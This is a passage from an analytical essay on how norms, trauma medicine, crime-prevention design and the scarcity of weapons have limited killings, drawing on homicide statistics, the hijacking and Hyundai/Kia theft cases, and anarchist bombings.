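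Sympathy for violence was much more common than action. In a 2011 survey by the Pew Research Center, 8 per cent of American Muslims, which would be about 140,000 adults, said that suicide bombing or other violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. Kurzman counted 20 Muslim Americans indicted over violent plots that year, or one for every 7,000 sympathisers. He argues that many people who praised Osama bin Laden were expressing defiance of the United States and did not want to live under his rule. Militants also had to compete with local nationalist movements for recruits, and most Muslims found the killing of civilians repugnant.

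People also think about ordinary murder far more often than they commit it. Eisner's team in Zurich asked 17-year-olds about violent thoughts in the past month and found an average of about 1.5 thoughts of murder each. At that rate, Swiss teenagers would have some 12.5 million such thoughts a year, compared with seven killings by people under 20. The question noted that people sometimes think about things they would never do, so these were not plans. But the desire for revenge has clearly not disappeared. The share of boys who had such thoughts rose from 3 per cent among the least victimised to 70 per cent among the most.

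Norms are not the only reason terrorists are few. Police catch some plotters early, and some sympathisers lack the skill, contacts or nerve to act. The attempt rate can rise quickly when action becomes easier. After the Islamic State group seized territory in Syria and Iraq, more than 40,000 foreigners travelled to join it. The worked example at the start assumed that the attempt rate stays the same when more people gain access to a weapon, but easier access might raise it by tempting people who would never have made a difficult attempt.

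### The people whom norms do not stop

The norms that changed in Europe mainly governed quarrels, where a man's reputation was at stake. Someone who spends months preparing a mass killing already has the patience and foresight that Elias thought civilisation taught people. He may also care only what a small group of admirers thinks of him, or not care what anyone thinks.

A strong norm can even give people a motive to kill. In early eighteenth-century Stockholm, women made up about 45 per cent of murder and manslaughter offenders, compared with 5 to 12 per cent of violent offenders in most European records of the past 800 years. Many of these women wanted to die but believed that suicide led to eternal hell, while a murderer could still hope for heaven. They therefore killed someone, usually their own child, in order to be executed. The death penalty and the ban on suicide were both meant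 to save lives, but together they led to these killings.

The number of deaths that norms prevent depends on which attackers they dissuade. Suppose they stop 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise attack. If all 100 would have killed the same number, deaths fall by 99 per cent. If the 99 would each have killed one person and the remaining attacker kills 10,000, deaths fall by less than 1 per cent. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people like that remaining attacker.

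Norms can still restrain such a person through the people around him. Those he asks for help can refuse, and relatives can call the police. Kurzman found that, of the 120 Muslim American terrorism suspects for whom the source of the first tip to the authorities was known, 48 were first reported by other Muslim Americans. This protection is weaker against someone who confides in nobody and needs no human help, and an attacker who can delegate the work to AI might not need any.

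## How much of the decline came from medicine?

Once someone has been shot in the stomach, police and norms can't help them. Whether the attack counts as a murder or an assault depends on what the bullet hit and how soon a surgeon can stop the bleeding. Better medicine can therefore lower the homicide rate even if attacks become more common.

Medicine cannot explain most of the European decline, which came before surgeons had anaesthetics, antibiotics or blood transfusions. *Have Americans Become Less Violent Since 1980?*, by the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman, collects death rates for gunshot wounds to the abdomen, which are usually fatal without good care. The rate was 87 per cent in the American Civil War and had barely fallen by the Boer War, which ended in 1902. Among civilian patients it was 30 per cent in 1960, 12 per cent in 1988 and about 8 per cent in 2020.

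Emergency care outside hospitals also improved late. Until 1966, funeral homes ran most American ambulances, and their two-man crews brought a stretcher but no medical equipment. In Vietnam, helicopters cut the time between wounding and surgery from several hours to about 35 minutes, and American cities copied the system in the 1970s. If medicine had a large effect on homicide, the effect should appear in American records from these decades.

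### Deaths per assault, 1960–1999

Harris, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Murder & Medicine*, made the best-known case that it did. They treated a homicide as an aggravated assault whose victim died. (American police use "aggravated assault" for serious attacks and for threats with a weapon.) Lethality is then the share of these attacks that end in death:

lethality = homicides ÷ (homicides + aggravated assaults)

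In 1960 police recorded 9,110 homicides and 154,320 aggravated assaults, so homicides made up 5.6 per cent of the total. In 1999 they recorded 15,522 homicides and 911,740 aggravated assaults, and the share was 1.7 per cent. Lethality, measured this way, had fallen by 70 per cent.

Harris and his colleagues then tested whether changes in weapons could explain the fall, and compared counties with different medical resources. Hoffman's *Murder & Medicine*, a set of charts based on their work, reports that changes in the mix of weapons accounted for only about 1 per cent of the fall. It also reports that lethality was 11 to 24 per cent lower in counties with a hospital, and a further 16 per cent lower in those that belonged to a regional trauma system. Deaths per car crash also fell by about two-thirds over the period, which fits a general improvement in care, although cars became safer too.

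The abstract of the 2002 article estimates that without these medical advances the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year, instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Hoffman's essay attributes a higher range of 50,000 to 115,000 to the same study. The lower range fits the police figures better. If assaults had stayed as lethal as they were in 1960, there would have been about 52,000 homicides in 1999 and 65,000 in 1993, when recorded violence peaked.

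Both ranges assume that serious attacks really became almost six times as common between 1960 and 1999. If police merely recorded more of them, the calculation overstates how many lives doctors saved, because it includes people who were never in danger.

### Eckberg's challenge

Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*, gives several reasons to think that police records exaggerate the rise in assaults. Emergency phone lines and computers made it easier to report and log an attack, and new laws required police to make arrests for domestic violence. The sociologist Christopher Jencks estimated that the share of reported assaults that police recorded almost doubled between 1973 and 1988. Most of these incidents were not close to being murders. In surveys from 1992 to 1998, 71 per cent of aggravated assaults caused no injury and only 12 per cent caused a serious one. Recording more threats and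 missed punches as assaults therefore makes violence look less deadly.

Eckberg replaced recorded assaults with serious injuries from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks tens of thousands of Americans each year about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Serious injuries include stab and gunshot wounds, broken bones, internal injuries and any other injury that put the victim in hospital for at least two days. The two measures of lethality show very different trends. Both denominators below include the deaths, and the survey column leaves out victims under 12.

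| Year | Deaths per 1,000 assaults in police records | Deaths per 1,000 serious injuries in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 56 | no data |
| 1973 | 45 | 59 |
| 1993 | 21 | 52 |
| 1999 | 17 | 59 |
| 2010 | 19 | 65 |

Either police in 1999 were recording almost three times as many assaults as they would have by the standards of 1973, or the survey was missing nearly two-thirds of the serious injuries it would once have found. The first explanation seems much more likely, because the survey lost respondents mainly after 1993. In that year 96 per cent of the households contacted still took part, and lethality in the police records had already halved.

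Hoffman objects that Eckberg takes deaths from one source and injuries from another, and that few people in the survey sample have been attacked. These problems make estimates for single years unreliable, but they would not easily hide a fall of two-thirds over 26 years. Hoffman also argues that American violence has not clearly declined since 1980 once the figures are adjusted for better survival. That adjustment relies on police counts of gun assaults, which include threats in which nobody fired, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the original study. Serious injuries in the survey, however, fell by more than half between 1993 and 2010.

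Canadian data also count against a large effect. Andresen, in *Homicide and medical science*, chose Canada because its medical technology was similar and guns and knives accounted for a steady share of its homicides. According to Eckberg, Andresen found the same fall in lethality as in the United States when he measured it using aggravated assaults, but no fall after 1980 when he used narrower measures such as attempted homicide. The test is imperfect because handguns' share of Canadian homicides roughly doubled over fifteen years, from 10 to 20 per cent, and deadlier wounds may have offset some medical progress.

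### How many victims can doctors save?

Trauma care raises the survival rate only by saving victims who would otherwise have died, and surgeons can save only some of them. A flat survival rate may therefore conflict less with the clinical evidence than it seems to. San Diego's trauma system cut preventable deaths by about 92 per cent between 1979 and 1986, but reviewers had judged only 11 per cent of trauma deaths preventable, so total deaths fell by about 10 per cent. Other studies that Eckberg cites commonly find that major trauma centres reduce deaths by 15 to 20 per cent.

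Among Americans murdered with guns from 1992 to 1995, 58 per cent died before receiving any care, so better hospital care could have saved at most 42 per cent of them.

If medicine had reduced deaths by 20 per cent, the 15,522 homicides of 1999 would have been about 19,400 without it. This probably underestimates the benefit since 1960, because it counts trauma centres but not better ambulances and other advances. The drop in deaths from abdominal wounds suggests a larger effect. But 52,000 is almost certainly too high, and the data are too poor to show where the true figure lies between the two.

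### Bigger bullets

Gunshot wounds are a better test than assaults because police and hospitals rarely dismiss them as minor. The share of people shot in assaults who died stayed at about 22 per cent from 2003 to 2012, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Uncorrected hospital data had shown a fall from 25 to 18 per cent. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported as a "medical triumph" that many more Americans were surviving gunshots than ten years earlier. The economist Philip Cook and his colleagues found that the apparent improvement came from faults in the hospital data, The Trace (2017) reported. More than a dozen hospitals had dropped out of the national sample, and some of their replacements treated far more shootings. Changes in how staff classified shootings of unknown cause also inflated the later figures.

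Elliott Haut, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, objected that the study assumes wounds stayed equally severe. If victims were arriving with more bullets in them, an unchanged death rate would mean surgeons had improved. This is a good objection, and there is some evidence for it, though from well before Cook's study period. At one Washington trauma centre, the average number of entry wounds per patient rose from 1.4 to 2.0 during the crack epidemic of the 1980s, as criminals switched from revolvers to semi-automatic pistols.

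The size of the bullet also affects whether a victim survives. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, examined 367 shootings in Boston between 2010 and 2014 for which police knew the gun's calibre, the approximate diameter of its bullets. The odds of death were 2.3 times as high with a medium calibre as with a small one, and 4.5 times as high with a large one. If small-calibre guns killed one victim in ten, medium-calibre guns would kill about one in five and large-calibre guns about one in three.

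Braga and Cook found no evidence that bigger guns were only a sign of intent, chosen by people more determined to kill. Calibre was unrelated to the number of shots, where they hit, the circumstances of the attack or the victim's characteristics. They estimate that gun homicides would have been 39.5 per cent lower if every gun had been small-calibre and nothing else had changed. That reduction is about twice the benefit usually found for a major trauma centre. However, the estimate comes from one city and cannot rule out differences in intent that police files don't show.

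Gunshot victims may since have become less likely to survive. *Situational and Victim Correlates of Increased Case Fatality Rates in Los Angeles* (Brantingham, Quintana-Navarrete and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of shooting victims who died rose from 15.9 to 19.7 per cent between 2005 and 2021, causing about 394 more deaths than if the rate had stayed the same. Guns may not be the main reason, because allowing for victims' age removed more than half of the upward trend. Older victims are more likely to die, and the average victim's age rose from 25 to 31.

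Spitzer, Pear and colleagues (2020) reported in *Incidence, Distribution, and Lethality of Firearm Injuries in California* that deaths per gunshot injury across California rose by about a fifth between 2005 and 2015, while the death rate among treated patients stayed level. The figures include suicide attempts, which are much deadlier than assaults and became a larger share of the total because injuries from assaults fell faster. The rise therefore does not by itself show that wounds became more severe.

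### The rise in lethality from 1994 to 2020

*Trends in the Lethality of Crime* (Berg and Rogers, 2025), a brief for the Council on Criminal Justice, reports a much steeper rise, from 2.0 homicides per 1,000 assaults in 1994 to 7.2 in 2020. Its assault figures come from the victim survey and include minor attacks and verbal threats, so its ratios are far lower than Eckberg's.

The homicide rate fell over the same period, from 10.5 to 7.5 per 100,000 people. Dividing each year's homicide rate by its lethality shows how far assaults must have fallen:

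1994: 10.5 ÷ 2.0 × 1,000 = 5,250 assaults per 100,000 people

2020: 7.5 ÷ 7.2 × 1,000 ≈ 1,040 assaults per 100,000 people

Assaults fell by 80 per cent but homicides by only 29 per cent. If assaults had been as lethal in 2020 as they were in 1994, the 2020 homicide rate would have been about 2.1. On these figures, Americans attacked each other far less often, but each attack became more likely to kill, which offset most of the benefit.

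Survey undercounting could account for much of the rise in lethality, because police find nearly all homicides but the survey misses many assaults. If the survey counted 80 per cent of assaults in 1994 but only 40 per cent in 2020, the true ratios would be 1.6 and 2.9, and lethality would have risen 1.8-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

These percentages are invented, but the survey does seem to miss most people with gunshot wounds. By its count, more than half of all gunshot victims from 2007 to 2011 died, whereas the share in hospital data was 18 per cent. If both are right about the number of deaths, the survey found fewer than one in five of the survivors. Young Black men, who face a high risk of being shot, are among the people least likely to answer it. Berg and Rogers's ratio for incidents involving guns also rose from 69.5 homicides per 1,000 assaults in 2014 to 207.1 in 2015, and guns can't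 have become three times as deadly in a year.

The year 2020 was also unusual, as lockdowns may have prevented many minor fights while doing less to stop shootings. Lethality was about 4.2 in 2019, calculated from the changes in homicide and assault that Berg and Rogers report, so more than half of the whole rise came in 2020.

Police records show a smaller increase. In the Council on Criminal Justice's *Less Frequent, More Deadly* (2025), homicides per 1,000 aggravated assaults and robberies in 17 large cities rose from 18.5 in 2018 to 22.2 in 2024. This ratio jumped by 31 per cent in 2020, then fell by 15 per cent in 2023 and 9 per cent in 2024, as the recent decline in American homicide began. Surgery doesn't change that much within a year, so shootings probably rose and then fell faster than other violent crime.

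### Fewer deaths in war

Better medicine also complicates claims that war has declined. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *Dead Wrong* (2014) that fewer battle deaths partly reflect better care for the wounded, so they do not prove that states and rebels fight less. A shorter version, *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated* (2014), describes healthier recruits, better surgery and control of bleeding, faster evacuation, and body armour. Historically, about three soldiers were wounded for each one killed, but for the United States the ratio is now at least ten to one.

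The rise in the ratio of wounded to dead affects which conflicts researchers count. Many data sets define a war by a fixed number of battle deaths, often 1,000. At the old ratio of three to one, a war with 1,000 dead had 3,000 wounded. At ten to one, a war with the same 4,000 casualties would have only about 360 dead and fall below the threshold. In the Belfer Center's *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, Fazal estimates that armed conflict has declined by 50 per cent since 1946 when measured by deaths, but by less than 20 per cent when the wounded are included.

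Fazal's correction is sound in principle, but its size is hard to estimate. Most recent wars have been civil wars in poorer countries, where, as Fazal acknowledges, soldiers benefit less from modern medicine. Even a well-organised army can lose that benefit. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a 2026 review, cites estimates of 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers wounded and 70,000 killed over two years of fighting. That is only two wounded for each death, which is lower than the historical ratio.

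If defence is judged by the number of deaths, a soldier who survives is still a success. Fazal's argument matters more when death counts are used to judge people's behaviour. Fewer deaths can't show that leaders have become more peaceful, just as a lower homicide rate can't by itself show that young men have become more restrained. Death counts also leave out the amputations and brain injuries that survivors live with.

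### When there are too many wounded

Hospitals save the most lives when victims arrive quickly and a few at a time. Suppose a city's surgeons can treat 50 badly wounded people in the first hours after an attack, and 10 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 60 per cent of those who have to wait. An attack that badly wounds 50 people kills five. One that wounds ten times as many kills 275, or 55 times as many, because 450 of the 500 wounded have to wait.

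American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had something close to the first situation. Helicopters could get a casualty to an operating room within the "golden hour", when treatment does the most good. The War Horse reports that this helped cut the death rate among casualties from 36 per cent in Vietnam to 10 per cent. Gath (2026) argues in *Conflict, CASEVAC, and the Golden Hour in the Age of Persistent Surveillance* that Western plans for evacuating the wounded still assume such conditions.

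Cheap drones have made wounds more frequent in Ukraine and ended fast evacuations. The chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his service's biggest challenge was losing the "golden hour", the first hour after injury, when treatment is most likely to save a life. In one case, robotic ground vehicles rescued three soldiers who had been lying wounded near the front for more than a month. Medical commanders told the Kyiv Independent in 2026 that such vehicles are often the last hope of evacuation, and that Russian drones now target them too.

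War can also leave hospitals short of staff. *Hospital care in times of crisis*, a 2026 review of whether German hospitals are ready for war, cites reports that some Ukrainian hospitals in contested areas lost up to 30 per cent of their staff. It also warns that rigid rules on who gets treatment could lead hospitals to treat patients "first come, first served", so that fewer survive.

Many hospitals have little spare capacity even in peacetime. In a survey of American emergency departments in 1998–99, 91 per cent reported overcrowding, and the United States lost 27 per cent of its non-rural emergency departments between 1990 and 2009. One later study found that a patient's odds of dying were 5 to 9 per cent higher when the department was crowded. Unlike vaccination, surgery for the wounded can only begin after an attack, so a city that wants to be ready for hundreds of casualties has to pay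 for surgeons and beds it will not need in most years.

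## How quickly are new opportunities for crime closed off?

A safer product can make an attack fail, whereas a trauma surgeon can only treat the injuries afterwards. But someone has to design and install the protection, which usually happens only after many losses.

The British criminologist Ken Pease described a cycle with three stages. A company launches a product with little thought for how criminals might exploit it. Offenders find the weakness and reap what Pease called a "crime harvest". Protection comes last and has to be added to products already in use. In *Gearing Up Against Crime*, Ekblom calls the result a "legacy" of crime. With cars and buildings, the legacy can last for years because people replace them slowly. Added protection also never works as efficiently as protection built in from the start.

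Manufacturers can put off designing against crime because owners, insurers, the police and bystanders bear most of the loss. *Design Against Crime*, a book edited by Ekblom, judges the incentives to do so still inadequate. One of its chapters reports what could be learned from an abandoned trial of clips to prevent handbag theft in bars. The researchers had some 2,000 clips made and had chosen 14 bars to test them in and 13 for comparison, but the company that owned the bars pulled out during the 2008 financial crisis. Whatever its exact reasons, the loss from any theft would have fallen mainly on its customers, who owned the bags.

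### Aircraft hijacking, 1968–1973

In May 1961 a hijacker diverted a Miami-to-Key West flight to Cuba. It was the first recorded hijacking of an American airliner, and there were only seven more by the end of 1967. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 from 1968 to 1972, or about 25 a year. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counts only hijackings of flights that left American airports, and finds 20 in 1968, 39 in 1969 and two in 1973. Both counts include failed attempts.

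Most early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba. In 1968 the authorities caught only 15 per cent of hijackers within a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a task force in February 1969. According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), the airlines had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers. The task force therefore looked for a measure that most passengers would never notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than seventy past hijackings to work out what the hijackers had in common, and by 1970 the major airlines were checking for weapons only on passengers who fitted a profile. Late that year, armed marshals began flying on selected routes, and their number peaked at about 1,200.

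Successful hijackings inspired imitators. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and disappeared. Seventeen others tried something similar and none got away with it, partly because a change to the planes' rear doors stopped them from opening in flight. Dugan and colleagues cite a study by Robert Holden, which estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average, while failed ones led to none. At those rates, the number of attempts grows if more than half succeed and shrinks if fewer than half do, so a defence that makes more hijackings fail can also reduce how many are attempted.

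From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. In February the FAA required police officers at the checkpoints, and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Landes counts one hijacking in 1973 and ten more by the autumn of 1976.

To estimate how many hijackings these changes prevented, Landes measured how hijackers had responded to the risk of capture before 1973 and projected that pattern forward. By this estimate, if there had been no screening and the risk of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by late 1976, on top of the 11 that took place, so the changes prevented at least 79 per cent of hijackings. Dugan and colleagues instead modelled the number of days between attempts. Based on their coefficient for flights from American airports, the rate of new attempts fell by about 80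 per cent after early 1973, allowing for an upward trend over the years.

The two estimates agree well, but neither can isolate the effect of the metal detectors, since three measures took effect within about a month. Hijacking might also have been a fad that was dying out anyway. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad. Halving the fad in 1968–72 would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, whereas catching 80 per cent of hijackers instead of 45 per cent would have prevented 68 to 78. The test is reasonable but imperfect, because other countries were tightening their security at the same time.

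Screening added about $194 million to security costs by late 1976, or 26 cents per passenger, not counting time spent in queues. Landes estimates that preventing each hijacking cost $3.2 million to $9.3 million in 1974 prices. Few hijackings in that period killed anyone, so it was not obvious then that the money was well spent.

Dugan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on hijackings by terrorists, but their coefficients imply a fall of 47 per cent for terrorists and 63 per cent for everyone else. The 123 terrorist cases are too few to tell whether terrorists responded less than others or about as much.

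### Immobilisers and keyless theft

For most of the twentieth century, a thief who could force the ignition could drive a car away. An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. The European Union required immobilisers in new cars from 1998 and Canada from 2007, but the United States never has. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body that collects insurers' claims, says in *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) that its earlier studies found significantly lower theft losses once manufacturers fitted the devices.

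The criminologists Graham Farrell, Nick Tilley and Andromachi Tseloni argue that immobilisers and better locks drove the fall in car theft across rich countries. In England and Wales, recorded vehicle theft fell by more than 80 per cent between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. Joyriding fell more than theft by professionals, who have other ways to take a car, and the average stolen car got older as thieves turned to models without immobilisers. A general decline in young men's willingness to commit crime would not obviously produce that pattern. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared Dutch cars built before and after the European rule on immobilisers, and concluded that the rule roughly halved car theft, even allowing for thefts that shifted to older cars.

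Pease goes further and credits product security with much of the general decline in crime in Western Europe and North America. The case for this is weaker, because assault also fell and no new device protects people from it. Farrell and his colleagues suggest that car theft leads to other crimes, since many offenders start with it and stolen cars are useful for robberies. That may well be true of some offenders, but it is much harder to test than whether an immobiliser protects the car it is fitted to.

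Thieves eventually found ways around the immobiliser. Many newer cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's key fob nearby. In a relay attack, thieves pick up the signal of a fob inside a house and pass it on to the car outside, which responds as if the fob were next to it. Other thieves connect to the car's diagnostic port. Recorded vehicle theft in England and Wales rose by more than half in the decade after its low point, partly because of keyless methods. Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* reports a similar shift in methods in the United States, although total vehicle thefts there fell by 16.7 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. These methods need special equipment, which may be why they have not brought back the mass joyriding of the 1980s.

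### Hyundai and Kia thefts in the United States

In 2015, 26 per cent of the Hyundai and Kia model lines on sale in the United States had an immobiliser as standard, compared with 96 per cent for other makes. The companies fitted immobilisers to the same models in Canada and Europe, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

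For years this made little difference. Before 2020, owners of the two makes filed theft claims about as often as other drivers, fewer than three a year for every 1,000 insured cars. The cars were easy to steal, but few people knew how. Then young thieves who called themselves the Kia Boys posted videos of a quick way to start the cars without a key, and stealing one became a way to win status among friends. The videos raised two of the four factors, the number of people able to attack and the attempt rate, while the cars stayed the same.

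Claims began to rise in mid-2020 and rose sharply from 2021. For the most vulnerable cars, they passed 37 per 1,000 in some months, more than twelve times the national average. Thieves in Minneapolis and Saint Paul stole 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). In Minneapolis alone, officials linked the 2022 thefts to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 road accidents.

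Hyundai and Kia offered a software fix in February 2023. Once the driver locks an updated car with the fob, it will start only with the key in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024) found 53 per cent fewer theft claims for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update. The institute's 2025 report of the same title, with another year of data, put the difference at 46 per cent for all theft claims and 52 per cent for thefts of the whole car. However, vandalism claims were 50 per cent higher for updated cars, probably because thieves broke in and then could not start them.

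By December 2024 only about 40 per cent of eligible cars in the institute's records had the update. That left about 3.9 million without it, though owners had scrapped some of these. The manufacturers had reported a higher share, about 60 per cent, in July 2024. Roughly a fifth of the affected cars could not take the software.

Theft claims for the eligible cars nevertheless fell by about 70 per cent between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. An update that cuts thefts by 46 per cent, installed in 40 to 60 per cent of cars, would directly lower the total by only 18 to 28 per cent. Most of the fall must have come from something else. Thieves may have given up on Hyundais and Kias because they could not tell which ones would start, the craze may have passed, and car theft was falling nationally. The 46 per cent figure is uncertain, because owners who get the update may also park more carefully.

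In December 2025 Hyundai and Kia reached a settlement with about three dozen state attorneys general, who alleged that thieves could bypass the companies' anti-theft software. The settlement requires the companies to fit immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States and to offer owners of existing ones a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition. Deccan Herald's *Hyundai, Kia agree to retrofit 4 million US vehicles* (2025) reports that owners have until the end of March 2027 to get the sleeve fitted. The companies estimate that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million, or about $125 a car.

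The companies had little reason to hurry, because they would have paid for the $125 sleeve while owners and insurers kept the savings. If an average theft claim came to $5,000, the most vulnerable cars were costing owners and insurers roughly $185 each per year at the peak, so the sleeve would have paid for itself in about eight months. Lawsuits eventually moved some of the cost back to the manufacturers, including through a $200 million settlement with owners in 2023.

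The thefts have not ended. In June 2026, police in Corpus Christi, Texas, were handing out free steering wheel locks because thefts of Kias and Hyundais were rising again there (Rackley, 2026, *Corpus Christi police warn of rise in Kia and Hyundai thefts*). *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. A sixteen-year forecast deserves little confidence when the crime depends so much on fashion, but the thefts could continue for years because cars last a long time and many owners will never visit a dealer for the sleeve.

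### Did offenders move to other targets?

If a fix stops a thief from starting a Hyundai, and the thief steals a Honda instead, the fix protects one owner at another's expense. This is called displacement. Ekblom's *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles* lists several forms of it, in which offenders change their method, time, place or type of target.

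National figures suggest that little such displacement happened with cars. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Hyundais and Kias made up 21 per cent of stolen vehicles in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2025. Given the fall in total thefts, this means that thefts of the two makes dropped by about 57 per cent in two years, and thefts of all other makes by about 30 per cent. Some displacement could still have occurred within the wider decline. Verisk's *Lower claims volume in 2025 masks shifting risks* finds that theft has become more concentrated on certain models, including some Infinitis and Acuras, but this may be the work of professionals rather than former Kia Boys.

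Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against unprotected ones. Thefts fell among Hyundais and Kias without the update too, and Pease notes that such side benefits are common when prevention covers only certain places.

Hijackers do not seem to have moved abroad in large numbers. Hijackings outside the United States fell from about 35 a year in 1968–72 to about 15 a year in 1973–76, as metal detectors spread to other countries. Terrorists may have been more willing to change tactics. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that other kinds of hostage-taking increased after airports installed metal detectors. A group with a political aim has more reason to look for another target than a joyrider, who may give up if no car is easy to steal.

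### What made the refits possible

| Case | Losses took off | First broad defence | Time until most targets had protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of US flights | 1968 | universal screening, January 1973 | about 5 years |
| Hyundai and Kia thefts | 2021 | software update, February 2023 | more than 3 years |
| Car theft in the European Union | decades before 1998 | immobilisers in all new cars, 1998 | about a decade after the rule, as drivers replaced old cars |

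The defence against hijacking took longer to arrive than the Hyundai and Kia update, but it then covered nearly everyone at once, because every passenger had to walk through an airport gate. The car companies had the update ready within about two years, but then had to wait for millions of owners to make appointments to have it installed. Software that updates itself over the internet avoids that wait.

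Having few organisations to deal with also helped governments. The FAA could give orders to a limited number of airlines, and the attorneys general had only two car companies to negotiate with. Nobody had comparable influence over the many people who supplied rifles to Enga.

Defenders also learned from a long series of small losses. Dailey had more than seventy hijackings to study, and the insurers could compare millions of cars with and without the update. Because each loss was small, both groups could try measures that might not work. The FAA's January 1972 order for tighter screening did not measurably reduce hijackings of American flights, and a year later the agency tried something stricter.

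The attacks of 11 September 2001 left no time for this kind of learning. American crews had long cooperated with hijackers because they assumed this was the best way to keep everyone alive. The men who seized four airliners that morning carried knives through screening and intended to die, so neither the risk of arrest nor the crews' cooperation could protect anyone. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field short of its target. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. US airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, nineteen months later. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and deliberately crashed the plane into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 other people aboard.

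## What has kept weapons of mass killing from small groups?

No terrorist has killed nearly as many people with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon as the hijackers of September 2001 killed without one. Such weapons may be too hard to obtain or make, or very few people may want them. Dynamite helps to distinguish between these explanations because it was cheap, effective and easy to get.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

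Alfred Nobel invented dynamite in 1866, and miners, quarry workers and railway builders around the world were soon using it. It was the first explosive much more powerful than gunpowder that civilians could easily buy. Jensen (2014) calls it the signature weapon of the anarchists, but Irish nationalists also took it up early, using it against British government and police targets from 1881 to 1885, according to the Australian magazine Overland. In Chicago in 1886, someone threw a bomb at police during a public meeting in Haymarket Square. Seven officers and four civilians died, some of them probably from police bullets.

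Outside the Russian Empire, anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 with bombs, guns and daggers between 1880 and 1914, according to Jensen (2009), *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*. That is fewer than five deaths a year. Some 400 million people lived in the Americas and Europe outside Russia, so the yearly risk of being killed was about one in 100 million, roughly a thousandth of the homicide rate in northern Europe at the time. The attacks caused so much fear partly because anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912.

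Russia had no anarchist terrorism before the revolution of 1905. In 1906 and 1907, political killers murdered about 4,000 people there, and the historian Anna Geifman attributes at least half the deaths to anarchists. Relative to population, that is several hundred times the rate elsewhere. Dynamite had been available for decades, but by then the central government had partly collapsed and much of the country was in revolt.

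Governments elsewhere responded with new laws and police work. Britain passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in 1883, and Germany, Austria and Belgium followed by 1886. After an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Switzerland in 1898, European governments met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. Its public results were modest, but police officials met in secret and agreed to share more information. In 1904 ten states signed a protocol in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and exchanging information about them, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign.

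Jensen credits better intelligence with stopping some attacks. In 1906, for example, Italian police found three bombs near a railway line that the king was about to use. But he cannot identify a case in which either international agreement stopped a terrorist. Explosives laws did not help against the killers of Empress Elisabeth, King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley, who used a blade or a revolver. Sometimes the police made things worse. Joan Rull, a paid informer in Barcelona, planted the bombs he was supposed to help find.

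Spain passed special laws, set up anti-anarchist squads and joined both agreements, yet anarchist violence continued there. In Italy, anarchist terrorism faded after 1900, when the government allowed more strikes and union activity and refused to pass special laws against anarchists. Italy also built one of the largest networks of police and informers abroad, which complicates the comparison. Still, the comparison supports Jensen's view that policing alone did not cause the decline, and that unions and socialist parties gave angry workers an alternative to terrorism.

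The small number of attackers explains the low death toll better than the response does. Italy had thousands of anarchists. If there were 5,000 across Europe and the Americas, and 1 per cent of them had killed one person each year, they would have killed 1,750 people in the 35 years to 1914, about eleven times Jensen's minimum. Dynamite's limited power also kept the toll down. One of the deadliest bombs, which an anarchist threw into Barcelona's opera house in 1893, killed about twenty people.

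### Designing a nuclear weapon was not the hardest part

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb from published sources alone. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the physicists finished their design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. A senior weapons designer later told them that a bomb built to their design would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

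The material would have been much harder to produce than the design. The planners estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, more than half a billion dollars in today's money. Running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

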